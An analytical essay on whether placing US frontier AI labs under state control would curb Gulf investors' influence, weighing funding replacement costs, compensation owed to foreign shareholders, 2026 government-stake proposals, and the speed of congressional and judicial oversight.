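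Private Emirati companies also do business with the Trump family. DAMAC Properties, a Dubai developer, paid Trump's companies $12.5 million during his first year back in office, according to CREW's *Trump's administration keeps rewarding his foreign business partners*. Shortly before the inauguration, DAMAC's chairman had stood beside Trump and promised at least $20 billion for American data centres, and Trump suggested that he could get the projects faster reviews. Trump later signed an order to ease data centre permits, but it helps every developer, so it is weak evidence of a favour to DAMAC. Under state control, however, the government would choose whose data centres a lab rents, and one of the candidates might be a developer that is paying the president's companies.

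### Replacing the Gulf's money

If the government removed Gulf investors, someone else would have to supply the money they would have put into future rounds. Nobody publishes how much of the labs' funding comes from the Gulf, but a rough estimate is possible.

The three labs raised about $248 billion in their main funding rounds of 2026: $133 billion for OpenAI, $95 billion for Anthropic and $20 billion for xAI. HUMAIN's $3 billion is the only Gulf contribution with a reported final sum, and it made up 15 per cent of xAI's round. A 15 per cent Gulf share of all three rounds would be about $37 billion, and a 5 per cent share would be about $12 billion. Gulf investors supplied more than 15 per cent of xAI's round, since MGX and QIA also took part. Their share was probably lower at the other two labs, since even the largest sum that Emirati funds discussed with OpenAI was a small part of what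 it raised.

Aschenbrenner put the Manhattan and Apollo programmes at about 0.4 per cent of GDP in their peak years, which gives a sense of what the government has been willing to pay for a national project:

| | Sum | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan or Apollo, peak year, scaled to today's economy | $134 billion | 0.4% |
| Biggest technology companies' spending on compute, 2026 | $670 billion | 2% |
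| The three labs' main funding rounds, 2026 | $248 billion | 0.7% |
| Gulf money in those rounds, if 15% | $37 billion | 0.1% |
| All the shares in OpenAI and Anthropic at their latest funding-round valuations | $2.2 trillion | 6.6% |

The technology companies' spending is five times the peak of either programme, but much of it comes from their own profits, so the government would not have to take it over. Replacing the Gulf's share of the labs' funding would cost about a quarter of what the Manhattan Project spent in its peak year, which the United States can afford. The government could also lend the money to private labs on condition that they refuse Gulf investment, which would be cheaper than buying them.

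State control could turn a small funding shortfall into a large one. Private investors might stop funding a lab whose main decisions the government made, because officials could put other goals ahead of profit. The government would then have to replace all $248 billion a year, nearly twice the peak of Apollo. It would also take on the labs' bills, including the nearly $1.5 trillion that Anthropic and OpenAI have together committed to compute over many years, though customers' payments would cover part of it.

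Gulf money would also remain in data centres. Newsio's *The Abu Dhabi investor that's funding AI while trying to save TikTok* reports that MGX joined Nvidia, Microsoft, BlackRock and xAI in a $40 billion purchase of Aligned Data Centers, which runs sites across North and South America. A state-owned lab that rented space from Aligned would be renting from a company partly owned by MGX. To end that tie, the government would have to avoid a growing number of American data centres or buy out their investors too.

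### What foreign shareholders would be owed

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use, including when the owner is foreign. In *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court held that a Russian company could claim compensation for shipbuilding contracts the government had taken during the First World War. Enemy property is an exception, which is why the government could seize IG Farben's interests in General Aniline without paying at the time. The UAE, Qatar and Saudi Arabia are American partners, so their funds could expect to be paid the market value of their shares.

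That could make a takeover very profitable for an early investor. MGX joined OpenAI's $6.6 billion round in October 2024, which valued the company at $157 billion. A fund that invested $1 billion in that round bought about 0.64 per cent of OpenAI. At November's valuation of $1.25 trillion, that stake would be worth $8 billion before accounting for dilution from shares OpenAI has issued since. American taxpayers would be paying Abu Dhabi several times what it invested, and it could spend the money on another AI company.

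Courts would probably take years to settle the price. OpenAI has no listed shares, and its target valuation fell by more than a tenth within weeks in October. The government could avoid most of this cost by ordering a fund to sell its shares to other investors, who would then pay for them. Congress similarly ordered ByteDance to give up control of TikTok. The fund might sue over a low price, but the government could remove it as a shareholder without buying the rest of the company.

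### The proposals for government stakes

None of the three best-known proposals of 2026 would remove a foreign shareholder. Trump said in June that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner of the AI companies. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that officials had discussed the idea with Altman for more than a year. OpenAI would donate shares to a public investment fund, which might pay dividends to American households. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) names Anthropic and xAI as other possible targets.

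Under Altman's version, which the Financial Times reported in July, every leading AI company would give 5 per cent of its equity to American sovereign funds (Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). OpenAI's share would be worth $62.5 billion at its November valuation. The transfer would dilute Gulf funds' stakes only slightly.

Senator Sanders's plan for a 50 per cent government stake would dilute foreign shareholders much more. A fund with 2 per cent of a lab would end up with 1 per cent, whether the lab issued new shares to the government or every shareholder gave up half of theirs. But half the shares might not give the government control. Because of the founders' special share at Anthropic, half of the ordinary voting shares would carry only about 25 per cent of the vote, and OpenAI's foundation would still appoint the company's directors.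 The government would need special rights or a change to each company's rules before it could refuse Gulf investment.

Public dividends would also give politicians a reason to welcome foreign business, because a government that had promised every household a payment would find it harder to give up a lab's foreign revenue.

In May 2026 the US Commerce Department agreed to take shares in GlobalFoundries, a chip maker that the Emirati fund Mubadala controlled for years and still partly owns, in return for a quantum computing grant. The government's stake will reportedly be about 1 per cent. Issuing those shares would slightly dilute the existing owners' stakes but wouldn't force them to sell.

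### Can voters, courts and Congress do better?

Supporters of state control can reasonably reply that a government may be as easy to tempt as a company, but the public has more ways to find out and more power to do something about it. Nobody outside SpaceX can vote out Musk, but voters can throw out a government that gets too close to a foreign state, Congress can make its officials testify, and courts can rule on what they did.

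The 2026 midterm elections support part of this. Corruption was the top concern of the voters who gave Democrats control of Congress, according to PBS News' *After taking control of Congress, Democrats vow major probes* (2026). According to OPB's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* (2026), the new majority will be able to subpoena records and make witnesses testify, and may investigate Trump's business interests. The incoming chair of the House Oversight Committee has promised to investigate the Trump family's cryptocurrency deals, whereas a private company's customers could not bring about a comparable investigation.

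But these checks were slow. The World Liberty stake stayed secret for a year until journalists, not Congress, uncovered it. In June 2026 Democratic senators were still asking the Republicans who ran the Senate to hold hearings (The Block, *Senate Democrats urge Republicans to hold hearings on Trump family crypto ties*, 2026). The new Congress meets in January 2027, two years after Tahnoon's side signed the deal. By then the UAE will have had chip licences for more than a year and looser rules for six months. Even a determined majority will struggle to reverse this, because Democrats don't have the votes to override a presidential veto (Gioino, *‘Lawyer up’*, 2026).

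The courts have been even slower. In October 2026 J. Benjamin Greenberg, a shareholder in Circle, which issues a competing stablecoin, sued Trump, World Liberty and Witkoff on Circle's behalf. The lawsuit relies on the foreign emoluments clause, which bars federal officials from accepting payments or gifts from foreign states without Congress's consent. World Liberty says it follows all American laws (Henderson (2026), in *Trump Crypto Lawsuit Targets $2B in UAE Deals*). Greenberg has to show that the deals harmed Circle, and one big order for a competitor's coin doesn't prove that Circle would otherwise have won that order. Similar lawsuits from Trump's first term never produced a final answer, because the Supreme Court treated them as moot once he had left office.

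In some cases, the labs' foreign ties became public faster. Amodei's message about seeking Gulf money leaked soon after he sent it, and funding announcements usually name the main investors. The contracts are private, so outsiders don't know what rights MGX has. But a government lab might be more secretive, because much of its work would probably be classified. Members of Congress could get private briefings but could not tell voters what they had heard.

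A Congress that can police a state-owned lab's foreign dealings can also police CFIUS and the officials who grant export licences. It could require senior officials to disclose any business they or their families do with a foreign government, and keep them out of decisions that affect that business. If Congress is too weak or too partisan to do this, it will be no better at supervising a president who runs OpenAI directly. So the reply is a good argument for stronger oversight, but it gives little reason to prefer state control to regulation.

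State control would also remove the lab as a separate decision-maker. Today, a foreign government that wants a lab's best model on its soil has to persuade the lab, and Washington can still stop the transfer. If Washington ran the lab, the foreign government would only have to persuade Washington. The extra check sometimes adds little, as with Stargate UAE, which both OpenAI and the Trump administration wanted. It matters more when either the lab or Washington objects, as Anthropic did when it gave up Chinese-owned customers that no law required it to refuse.
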